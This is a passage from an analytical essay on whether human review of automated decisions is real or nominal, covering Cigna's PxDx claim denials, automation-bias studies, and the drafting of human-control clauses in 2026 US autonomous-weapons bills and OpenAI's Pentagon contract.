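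### The reported 1.2 seconds at Cigna

Many American states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna handled some of these reviews with a system called PxDx, which compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. When the diagnosis wasn't on the list, company doctors signed off on rejecting the claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

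Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is about 100 hours of the doctors' time in total. At ten minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 50,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that the system existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. In court it called the article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. In a later filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

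The evidence on Cigna is stronger than the evidence on Lavender because the review times come from company spreadsheets rather than one person's memory. Cigna's best defence would be that people exercised judgment earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justify which tests. Michael Carey makes a similar argument about officers who set a weapon's limits in advance. Cigna's defence is reasonable where a test is plainly useless for a condition.

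But a list can't take account of the individual patient. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, which had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. He appealed and lost, but an outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test. His case doesn't show how often such denials are wrong, and neither would appeals, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal.

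### How often reviewers override the software

Some official guidance has treated disagreement with the software as proof that a person is deciding, warning that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decision may count as solely automated.

The rate at which reviewers override software means little without the software's error rate. Suppose software handles 10,800 cases and is wrong in 1% of them. A perfect reviewer would override it 108 times. If the software is instead wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override it 108 times, the override rate is still 1%, but they have missed at least 972 of 1,080 errors. If Lavender was wrong about one name in ten, careful reviewers should have rejected roughly a tenth of the names. Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, says lawyers and commanders rejected some of the machine's proposals, but the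 rejection rate would be far more useful.

Reviewers who often override software can still make bad decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies of American judges who received software estimates of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. The judges often overrode recommendations to release people and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

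The rate can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A measurement from the tool's first months would have overstated its lasting influence.

Green's main study covers 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, though none of the seven defines it precisely. Green compared the oversight duties these texts give people with evidence from earlier experiments and field studies, and concluded that people can't reliably perform them. He thinks the policies make matters worse because they reassure the public about flawed software and shift the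 blame for its mistakes from agency leaders to front-line staff. He proposes that agencies provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval, before they use the software.

This is a strong argument against relying on human review to catch errors. It is weaker evidence that the review is nominal, since a judge who overrides the software for bad reasons has still made the decision. A law may reserve a decision for a person even where software is more accurate, for instance so that someone has to answer for it. Newer work has the same limit. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of over a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This finding is relevant to whether people and AI should work together, but much less relevant to which of them makes the decision.

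Green's survey also predates the EU's AI Act and Britain's 2025 statute. Ten of the 41 documents it covers concern two controversial kinds of risk tool, so its proportions do not describe oversight policies in general.

### Planted errors and what experiments have found

The most direct test is to slip recommendations known to be wrong into the reviewers' queue and count how many they catch. The tester also has to count how often reviewers accept correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Someone must be able to stop the planted cases before anyone acts on them, especially if the recommendation is an air strike.

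Reviewers may learn to recognise planted errors, or the tester may make them too easy to spot. Small tests are also unreliable. If a reviewer catches nine planted errors out of ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

Experiments on automation bias use a similar method. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

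Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates of following its advice were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Excluding the trials with correct advice therefore roughly doubles the apparent problem. The study also classed about 45% of trials in both groups as rejecting correct advice. But it counted advice as followed only when someone changed their answer, so this figure seems to include trials in which people were already right.

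The result suggests that military training may reduce automation bias, but the experiment can't establish this because the cadets did better than the public in the practice rounds and took the survey three years later, in 2025. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a danger when the software raises no alarm. And identifying aircraft in a classroom survey is very different from approving targets for twelve hours a day.

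Other recent evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on working conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Loan officers or doctors may therefore do better at work than participants do in experiments, unless their employers give them just as little reason to care about the answer.

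The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors' use of AI in pathology. A short review time alone is therefore not enough to infer that reviewers are deferring to the machine.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of simulated parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This measure has the same weakness as the override rate. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where wrong advice led a person to change a correct first answer. An agency could apply this measure to its reviewers by having them record a provisional decision before they see the software's. Green cites evidence that this step can also improve the final decision.

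### Access to evidence and freedom to refuse

A reviewer who sees only a score has no basis for disagreeing with it. The simplest measure is the share of decisions in which the reviewer opened the underlying evidence before deciding. If the former Cigna employees are right, that share was close to zero for PxDx denials. According to the NZ Herald account, an analyst using the Israeli system could open the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not know when to be suspicious of the software.

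A reviewer can open a file without reading it, and the software's own explanation is not independent evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. A better check is to have reviewers justify a sample of their decisions without mentioning the software's score.

Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the five to measure. Almost every reviewer has formal authority to disagree, but refusing may have worse consequences for the reviewer than approving. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report that the company punished slow doctors, but a doctor who opened every file would have stood out. Two former Israeli commanders said their intelligence unit's emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take concerns directly to senior commanders.

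An investigator can compare the clicks, minutes and signatures needed to refuse with those needed to approve, and find out what happened to reviewers who refused often. If no one was punished, that may only be because no one refused. Extra steps are not always a bad sign. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for any override, which might discourage a tired reviewer from correcting an error but might also stop a prejudiced one from detaining someone without good cause.

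Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* raises a broader objection to tests like these. It accepts that a poor interface can make an operator's intervention "more symbolic than substantive", but argues that designers and commanders also exercise judgment, often with more effect. If so, an operator's poor results would not prove that no human had decided. This is a good reason to test people at every step of the decision inventory, but it does not excuse nominal review at a step that the standard reserves for the operator.

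### How practice can change what the words mean

Nominal review can become a legal problem as well as a practical one, because if nobody objects to it for years, the institution can argue that "human review" has always meant this. Treaty law gives such arguments some weight where later practice shows that the parties agree, and national courts may also be reluctant to condemn a long-standing arrangement.

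Courts have sometimes accepted a person's formal discretion without testing how that person used it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that people often don't notice how much a score has influenced them. Still, the case does not show that the judge's review was nominal.

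The Cigna case comes closer to the full sequence. A former official recalled thinking that PxDx "might fall into a legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it. Cigna then used it for more than a decade, and other insurers reportedly had similar systems. When patients sued, Cigna argued that its health plans gave it discretion to use an algorithm to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the court disagreed, according to Mondaq, because the plans required a "medical director" to make that decision, so Cigna's long use of PxDx had not changed what that term meant.

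The ruling is preliminary. At that stage a judge assumes most of the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the court has not found that Cigna's doctors failed to review anything. Courthouse News reports that claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition went forward. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, states that the parties were still exchanging evidence and the court had set the trial for November 2027.

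The case also shows why bad practice can go unchallenged for so long. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the federal court in Sacramento found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter and that none existed for these three plaintiffs, who had no evidence to the contrary. Patients who can't tell how an insurer reviewed their claims can hardly object to the method, so their silence is poor evidence that they accept it.

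The argument that Lavender could change the meaning of human control is more speculative. Other governments can't be said to accept a practice whose details are secret and disputed. Israel's denial also weakens the argument, because a government that says its analysts examine every target is endorsing that requirement. An analyst who skips the examination is therefore breaking the rule, not reinterpreting it. The argument would be stronger if a government announced that twenty seconds was enough and other governments said nothing.

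None of these cases shows nominal review going unchallenged and then becoming the accepted meaning of a human-control standard. The idea that this could happen is an inference from how lawyers use practice and precedent. For example, the Obama administration relied on a 1975 statement to defend its reading of "hostilities". The Amsterdam appeal court's refusal to accept Uber's symbolic reviews as human intervention is evidence against it. Proof would require records showing that reviewers had stopped deciding, and a later ruling, manual or official statement that cited their practice as the reason for reading the standard more loosely.

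## Drafting a clause that resists reinterpretation

Careful wording can make it harder for an agency to argue later that no official had to read a file, though it can't make an official read one. Drafters choose which decisions to reserve for humans, what does and doesn't count as a human making them, whether to set numerical minimums, how to cite other texts, whether to state a purpose, and which way to resolve doubt. Each choice rules out some readings but has a drawback, usually that the clause becomes less flexible or the other side less willing to sign.

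The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) makes some of these choices carefully and barely addresses others. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 8 June 2026 as S. 4697, and it is not law. It would regulate American weapons that use AI to propose, rank or attack targets.

### Which decisions, and whose

Listing the decisions reserved for people prevents disputes over whether a text reserves a step at all, which recurred throughout the UN talks. S. 4697 mostly lists a planner's decisions. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time, an area and a set of potential targets that people have designated, and a commander must review any material expansion of the targets or area. The bill doesn't explicitly require a check on each target, though its duty to "analyze the output" may imply one.

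The bill would also require each weapon's controls to show clearly which actions people perform and which the weapon performs. That would help anyone checking whether this division later changes, but the bill mostly leaves the Pentagon to decide who does what.

Readers of a list tend to infer that a machine may take any step the drafter left out. A sentence stating that omission does not imply permission will reduce this risk. The drafter also needs a separate list for each kind of use, such as missile defence and planned strikes.

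A clause with good requirements can still fail if it assigns them to the wrong person. S. 4697 gives "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over force to a "designated commander", whom it defines as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. This could be a general responsible for thousands of strikes. She can't look at every target, so military lawyers would have to interpret her "judgment" as something she can exercise from headquarters, such as approving a plan. The bill supports that reading by letting her answer for a whole "class of engagements". It makes sense to hold a senior officer accountable, but the clause also needs to name a more junior person who makes the decision.

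### What counts as deciding

S. 4697 defines thirteen terms, but not "discretion", "judgment" or "control". A useful definition describes something a witness could have seen, such as an officer examining a photograph or giving an order.

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, defines its central phrase, but so weakly that most of the protection is lost. "Ultimate human responsibility" means the "ability" of a commander or operator to exercise "informed human agency", so a person who never uses that ability still satisfies the definition. The bill then requires weapons to let people supervise and stop them "when appropriate given system design". If engineers build a drone with no radio link, supervising it is arguably not appropriate given its design, so a requirement meant to constrain the design would instead depend on it.

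A House bill has a similar weakness. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", meeting the weakest of the three would be enough. The bill also has a much better provision, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. A military lawyer would struggle to argue that a commander had done this if no such source existed.

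The more exactly a clause describes an act, the more it depends on how people work today. A rule that an officer must "examine a photograph" fits badly once analysts use radar or sound. Drafters can instead describe what the officer must learn (what the object is, and who is near it) without specifying the medium.

### Exclusions

Drafters should include an exclusion, a statement of what does not satisfy the clause, to rule out the reading they most expect from the other side. S. 4697 copies one from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, under which a "specific target group" cannot be a general class such as a model of tank. The Pentagon therefore couldn't classify a weapon as semi-autonomous just because an officer had set it to attack any tank of a certain model.

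However, the exclusion affects only how the weapon is classified. It would count as autonomous, and the bill permits autonomous weapons that pass a senior review. Under another provision, a drone that loses contact with its operator must not attack targets, including "general classes or specific types of targets", that an operator has not previously selected. This implies that an operator may select a general class in advance, and that the drone may then find and attack targets in that class on its own. A lawyer could cite this provision as evidence that Congress accepted selection by class.

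Exceptions need as much care as exclusions. S. 4697 exempts some defensive systems where there is too little time for a person to authorise each interception and nobody is likely to die or suffer serious injury. The exemption covers systems used only against incoming munitions, rockets and missiles, "or", as a separate item, "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff's drafters presumably meant defences against enemy drones, but as written the clause exempts drones themselves. Another exception covers systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. It could exempt software that proposes targets, and officers may have the most trouble exercising judgment when they use such software.

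### Minimum numbers

Numerical requirements are the hardest to reinterpret, but S. 4697 does not specify how long an officer must spend on a target. It provides only that testing "may include" whether operators have "enough time to exercise judgment".

A minimum of five minutes per target would require few officers in a planned campaign, though opponents usually object that war moves too fast for any minimum. According to the sworn testimony mentioned earlier, American forces struck or processed 2,000 targets in 96 hours. At five minutes each, those targets would take 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours. Six officers working eight hours a day could have done this in those four days. Because targets arrive in bursts and a real force would want some slack, it would perhaps need twelve. However, a five-minute delay would be fatal for the crew of a ship under missile attack.

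A minimum review time has two less obvious problems. People start treating it as the right amount, so an officer who has an hour to review a doubtful target stops after the required five minutes. Someone can also count the same five minutes toward forty targets, so the clause has to require the officer to consider only one target during that time. Even then, the minimum measures how long the officer was present more than how carefully they thought. A clause can require planted errors to test that, but a required detection rate would be easy to meet if the errors were easy to spot.

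### Static and dynamic reference

Many clauses take part of their content from another document. A static reference incorporates that document as it stood on a stated date, while a dynamic reference follows it as it changes. S. 4697 uses static references for two Pentagon policies, the February 2020 ethical principles for AI and a June 2022 implementation plan, each "as in effect on January 1, 2025", nineteen days before the change of administration. If the Pentagon later rewrote its principles, the law would still require the old ones.

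The technique prevents redefinition from outside, but not reinterpretation of the frozen words. The 2020 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase that S. 4697 would freeze but the Pentagon could still interpret as it liked. The bill also refers to rules of engagement and weapon safety rules without dates, and the military can rewrite those rules.

Copying a policy's text into the clause is safer than citing the policy. S. 4697 reproduces much of the directive's senior review procedure in its own text, so Congress would have to amend that text openly to change it. However, with either copying or a static reference, later improvements to the policy don't reach the clause. A drafter can reduce this drawback with a one-way reference, under which the dated version applies except where a later one requires more of a person. Since a revision may tighten one step and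 loosen another, the versions have to be compared step by step.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

The difference between static and dynamic reference was central to a 2026 contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten. A few hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle with the Pentagon.

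OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes". The clause bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The next sentence cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in such weapons must undergo rigorous testing.

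OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the company's systems must keep to current standards even if the government changes them. When someone asked about "applicable law", Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, answered that the company meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words don't do this. Their argument has three parts:

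1. **The wording.** "Lawful" and "applicable" ordinarily refer to the law when someone acts. The dated citation appears only in the sentence on testing, where it describes the directive and does not incorporate it.
2. **The missing clause.** Investment contracts sometimes contain a "freezing clause", which states that only the law in force at signing will govern. Such clauses would be pointless if "applicable law" already had that meaning.
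3. **The precedents.** In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost the lifetime rail passes they had received in 1871 because Congress had since banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to follow "all applicable statutes", and the Supreme Court treated this as covering later statutes too.

The first two points are convincing. A court might give weight to OpenAI's intent, but mainly if the Pentagon shared it, and nothing published shows that it did. The lawyers Howard and Versweyveld quote mostly agree. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI says the department "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants".

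The precedents establish only that a contract can't stop Congress from legislating, and that nobody can enforce a promise the law has since forbidden. But a promise to use software for fewer purposes than the law allows doesn't restrict Congress, and the Pentagon could still legally keep it after relaxing its directive. In *Winstar*, the Court also held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. OpenAI could probably have secured a valid limit, though if the Pentagon broke it, a court might have awarded OpenAI money rather than ordering the Pentagon to stop.

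Even a successful freeze might have offered little protection. The contract's bar applies where policy requires "human control", but the directive's central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American government told the UN in 2018 that judgment and control are different things. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the bar hardly ever applies, under the 2023 text or any other. OpenAI would have to reply that the directive leaves the choice of target to the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon, and that this is human control. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover fully autonomous weapons, which OpenAI promised to keep its models out of.

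A better clause would not have depended on any outside policy: "The department will not use the system to choose or attack a target unless a person has approved that target, even if law or policy would allow it." The Pentagon might well have refused to sign this, because it had just fallen out with Anthropic over similar limits.

The parties improved another part of the contract within days. On 2 March, OpenAI announced new wording under which, "for the avoidance of doubt", the department understands the surveillance limits to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data it has bought. The contract itself now records a shared reading of one disputed point, which makes it much harder for either side to adopt a different reading later. OpenAI announced no similar addition on weapons.

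OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud service, keeps control of their safety systems, and assigns cleared staff to the work. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Astral Codex Ten objects that a model in the cloud could steer a weapon remotely, as human pilots do. If OpenAI can block uses that the contract permits, that power matters more than the disputed clause, but the company has published too little for outsiders to judge whether it can. President Trump's order of June 2026 to update the directive has made the question more urgent.

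### Purpose

A purpose clause guides readers in cases the drafters never imagined, but it can also weaken the rule. If the stated purpose is "to protect civilians", an armed force with an accurate machine can argue that removing the officer serves that purpose better. A purpose that concerns the decision itself is safer, for example "so that a person who could have refused makes each decision to use force and answers for it". S. 4697 has no purpose clause.

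Experiments suggest that drafters shouldn't rely on a rule's purpose to correct bad wording. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida, 2020) tested the dispute between Hart and Fuller on ordinary people. Participants considered cases in which someone violated a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither, and judged whether the person had broken the rule. Wording and purpose both influenced their answers, but wording had more effect. Participants gave more weight to purpose when conditions favoured a quick, intuitive answer, and kept closer to the text when conditions encouraged analysis.

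*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen et al., 2022) extended this to fifteen countries, with 5,794 participants across its studies. Most people again favoured the letter of a rule over its spirit, though the margin varied widely between countries. Legal experts did so more than laypeople, and were better at ignoring whether they approved of the conduct they were judging. The researchers also rewarded pairs of players for interpreting rules the same way without communicating. This pushed the players towards the literal meaning, probably because it is the easiest one for strangers to agree on.

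These findings support putting the protection in the operative words, since a military lawyer with time to analyse a clause is likely to start with its text. But the participants were judging other people's conduct under simple rules and had nothing to gain from either answer. An armed force has a stake in how its own obligation is interpreted, which may matter more than a general preference for text or purpose.

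### Doubt

Drafters can also decide in advance how to resolve unclear cases. Kelly's bill does this permissively, by barring any reading that would prohibit autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats, as long as "human supervision remains part of the operational design". The opposite rule would require a person to take a step whenever it is unclear whether a person must.

A rule like this gives the institution a reason to ask for clearer wording, because vague wording now delays it. In an emergency, however, a hesitant operator may wait for approval that nobody intended to require, so the rule works best alongside a narrow exception for defence against attacks already under way. An institution can also still avoid the rule by declaring that there is no doubt.

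### The Senate's defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill was the best chance of putting a human-control standard into American law in 2026, but the Senate committee's text left the central phrase undefined. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft for fiscal 2027 would have the Pentagon ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft adds some content to that phrase by requiring that systems allow people to supervise them and intervene, give operators adequate data, and keep records of how they selected targets. Systems must also comply with "Department of Defense policy", but the draft apparently doesn't tie this to the policy as of a particular date, so the Pentagon could change part of the requirement without Congress by revising its policy.

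Two of the bill's prohibitions differ in how easily they could be reinterpreted. One bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which leaves little to argue about because it names the decision it prohibits. The other, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), bars lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A programmer could claim to have incorporated human judgment when writing the software. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, which a lawyer could cite as a competing purpose.

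S. 4697 is stricter than the committee's text on target groups and dated references, but neither defines "judgment". If Congress enacted the committee's version, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase on its own. It could still decide what "appropriate" means, and could argue that Congress enacted the words knowing that the Pentagon read them flexibly.

Negotiators could still change every phrase quoted here, because Congress had apparently enacted neither by early December. The Senate committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9 in June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, which also reports that the House version requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. On 14 July a motion to move towards debating the Senate bill failed by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense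 Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, attributes the Democrats' opposition mainly to the war with Iran. Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with the committee's in mid-October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, and Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill on 17 November, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*.

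### Redrafting "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Suppose a drafter wants to replace the phrase for planned strikes, and is willing to let software nominate targets. The first step names the decisions and the person:

> An officer must verify each target, weigh the expected harm to civilians, and authorise the attack. The officer must also fix the area and period in which the weapon may operate.

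This already prevents the programmer's argument, because a programmer is not the officer. But "verify" and "authorise" can still mean a glance and a click. The second step defines them and adds exclusions:

> Verifying a target means examining evidence of what it is, from a source other than the software that proposed it. Authorising an attack means ordering it against a target the officer has verified. Choosing a class of target does not authorise an attack, and neither does failing to stop one.

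The third step adds a number, a purpose, a rule for doubt and an exception with a static reference:

> The officer must spend at least five minutes on each target and consider no other target during that time. This clause is meant to ensure that each decision to attack is made by a person who could have refused and who is accountable for it. If it is unclear whether this clause requires a step, the officer must take it. An operator-supervised weapon, as Directive 3000.09 defined that term on 25 January 2023, may intercept munitions flying towards people without a separate decision on each munition.

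| Step | Original phrase | After the first step | After the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the class of target | Left open | Not mentioned | Not enough to authorise an attack |
| Nominate | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Software may do it |
| Verify | Left open | Required for each target | Required, with separate evidence and five minutes |
| Weigh civilian harm | Left open | Required for each target | The same |
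| Authorise | Left open | Required for each target | Required, by an order after verification |
| Set time and area | Left open | Required | The same |
| Abort | Left open | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, except for missile defence |

The marks for the original phrase are based on that phrase alone, though the rest of the directive fills some of these gaps. The new clause is about thirty times as long as the phrase it replaces. It also omits a duty to call off an attack after launch, which a full version would need.

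### Three hostile readings

Drafters can test a clause by giving it to someone who wants to get around it. A capable lawyer for an armed force could try at least three arguments.

Software proposes an enemy brigade of 300 vehicles spread over a valley. An officer examines the evidence for five minutes and orders an attack on "the target". Because the draft never defined that word, the whole brigade can count as one target. One fix is to define a target as a single object, or a group whose members all appear in the evidence the officer examined. The clause should also make clear whether drones may follow each tank if the group scatters after the officer has seen it. A strict drafter would require a new decision, which would be a military disadvantage because a drone that had lost contact would have to give up the chase.

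**A second program could count as another source.** The draft requires evidence from a source other than the software that proposed the target. An armed force could comply by buying a second program to summarise the drone video and having the officer spend five minutes reading the summary. A tighter version would demand an original image or recording, or a report by a named person who had examined one. That wording works for now, but cameras increasingly use AI to process their own pictures, and in a few years there may be no "original" image in the ordinary sense. The House bill's "non-AI source" has the same problem, although the bill limits the requirement to five years.

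The draft clause sets no limit on the age of the evidence, so an officer can comply by verifying a building on Monday for a weapon that attacks on Friday, even if families move in on Wednesday. Outdated data also reportedly lay behind the American strike on the Iranian girls' school. The clause needs a maximum age for the evidence, probably an hour for mobile targets, and a new check of who is present for fixed ones. As a result, forces will miss some opportunities for lawful strikes.

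Language models can help find such gaps before an opponent does. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) examines the written principles that govern AI systems, which different readers can also interpret differently. A panel of interpreters applied rules to 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, and the researchers used the disagreements to identify and revise ambiguous rules. The revisions made the panel's judgments noticeably more consistent, as did instructions on how to interpret the rules.

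A drafter could test a weapons clause by generating several hundred hypothetical strikes and checking where language models disagree about whether the officer complied. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may share a reading that a determined lawyer would reject. Asking each model to argue the armed force's case is probably more useful.

None of this prevents an officer from examining good evidence for five minutes, considering one target at a time, and still approving everything because her commander dislikes refusals. The words "could have refused" give her grounds to complain, but someone still has to hear the complaint.

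### When precision backfires

Many people who work on these rules think precise drafting is a mistake. Their first argument is that precise wording goes out of date. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that with AI "you're going to create a policy", then find it outdated six months later. Michael Horowitz defends the 2023 directive partly because its drafters made it adaptable. They have a point, since the term "original image" in the repaired clause above may be outdated by the end of the decade.

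Precision also invites evasion, because an exact rule shows people where it stops. A force that must examine each "target" will start to consider what else it could call the things it attacks. A vague standard leaves people less sure what they can get away with, at least if someone independent applies it. A precise clause also keeps any mistake in force until someone amends it, for example if five minutes turns out to be too short or the Pentagon's principles of January 2025 contain an error.

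Combining a precise minimum with a general duty helps, because an officer who meets every number but ignores an obvious doubt still breaks the rule. The purpose and doubt provisions partly do this. It also helps to schedule a review, after which the legislature must vote again on the numbers. A June bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the main source of the committee's text, would instead require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). That lets the requirement end without another vote and gives great power to whoever sets and measures the threshold. A fixed date, such as the House bill's five years, is cruder but harder to manipulate.

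The objection is strongest when a text is hard to amend. Two parties to a contract can correct a bad number quickly, so a contract can be very precise, and OpenAI had little reason to borrow its limits from policies that the other side controls. Congress reconsiders its defence bill every year, which is often enough to correct a minimum review time. But in a treaty that can be amended only by consensus, a five-minute rule could bind armed forces for decades after everyone knew it was wrong, and they would probably respond by reinterpreting it. Negotiators of such a treaty would do better to reserve two or three decisions for humans in plain words, such as authorising each attack and limiting its area, and put the numbers in an annex that a large majority can change.

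## Deciding who may interpret the clause and who must be told

A clause requiring an officer to spend five minutes on each target restrains an armed force very little if the force's own lawyers make the final decision on what "target" means. Drafters therefore have to settle who holds interpretive authority (the power to decide for others what a text means), who can challenge a reading, which readings the institution must publish, and whether a new reading lapses unless somebody confirms it.

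### When American judges defer

For forty years, American judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this practice, called Chevron deference after the 1984 case that began it, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still draw on the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since. An agency that loosens a long-held reading of a human-control standard will therefore have more trouble defending its reading in court than an agency that has never changed its reading.

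However, a statute can give an agency discretion, and the Supreme Court named "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that may do so. When a statute does so, a judge checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of its discretion and gave proper reasons. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's defence bill, the Pentagon would therefore have a stronger claim to read "appropriate levels of human judgment" flexibly. The medical software statute's phrase "independently review the basis" contains no such word, so a court would probably decide for itself what the phrase requires.

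Courts still give some deference to an agency's interpretation of its own rules. In the Supreme Court case *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, had won disability benefits from 2006 and wanted them backdated to 1982, when he first applied. A rule allowed this if officials had failed to consider "relevant" service records. Kisor had found records confirming that he fought in a particular operation. The agency called them irrelevant because it had originally refused him over his diagnosis and had never doubted that he fought.

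The Court sent the case back and listed conditions for deferring to the agency. A judge must first exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation and still find the rule ambiguous. The agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its considered judgment. A judge should also refuse to defer to a new reading that causes "unfair surprise" to regulated parties.

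The rule on unfair surprise protects companies better than it protects the people a human-control standard is for. A lender could complain of unfair surprise if an agency suddenly decided that human review takes at least ten minutes, but would have no reason to object if the agency decided that ten seconds was enough. The loan applicant might object, but is not a party the agency regulates.

Kisor also argued that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules and interpret them later as they please. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for four of the nine justices, replied that there was no real evidence for this and that agencies have strong incentives to write clearly.

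### The EU's "essential elements"

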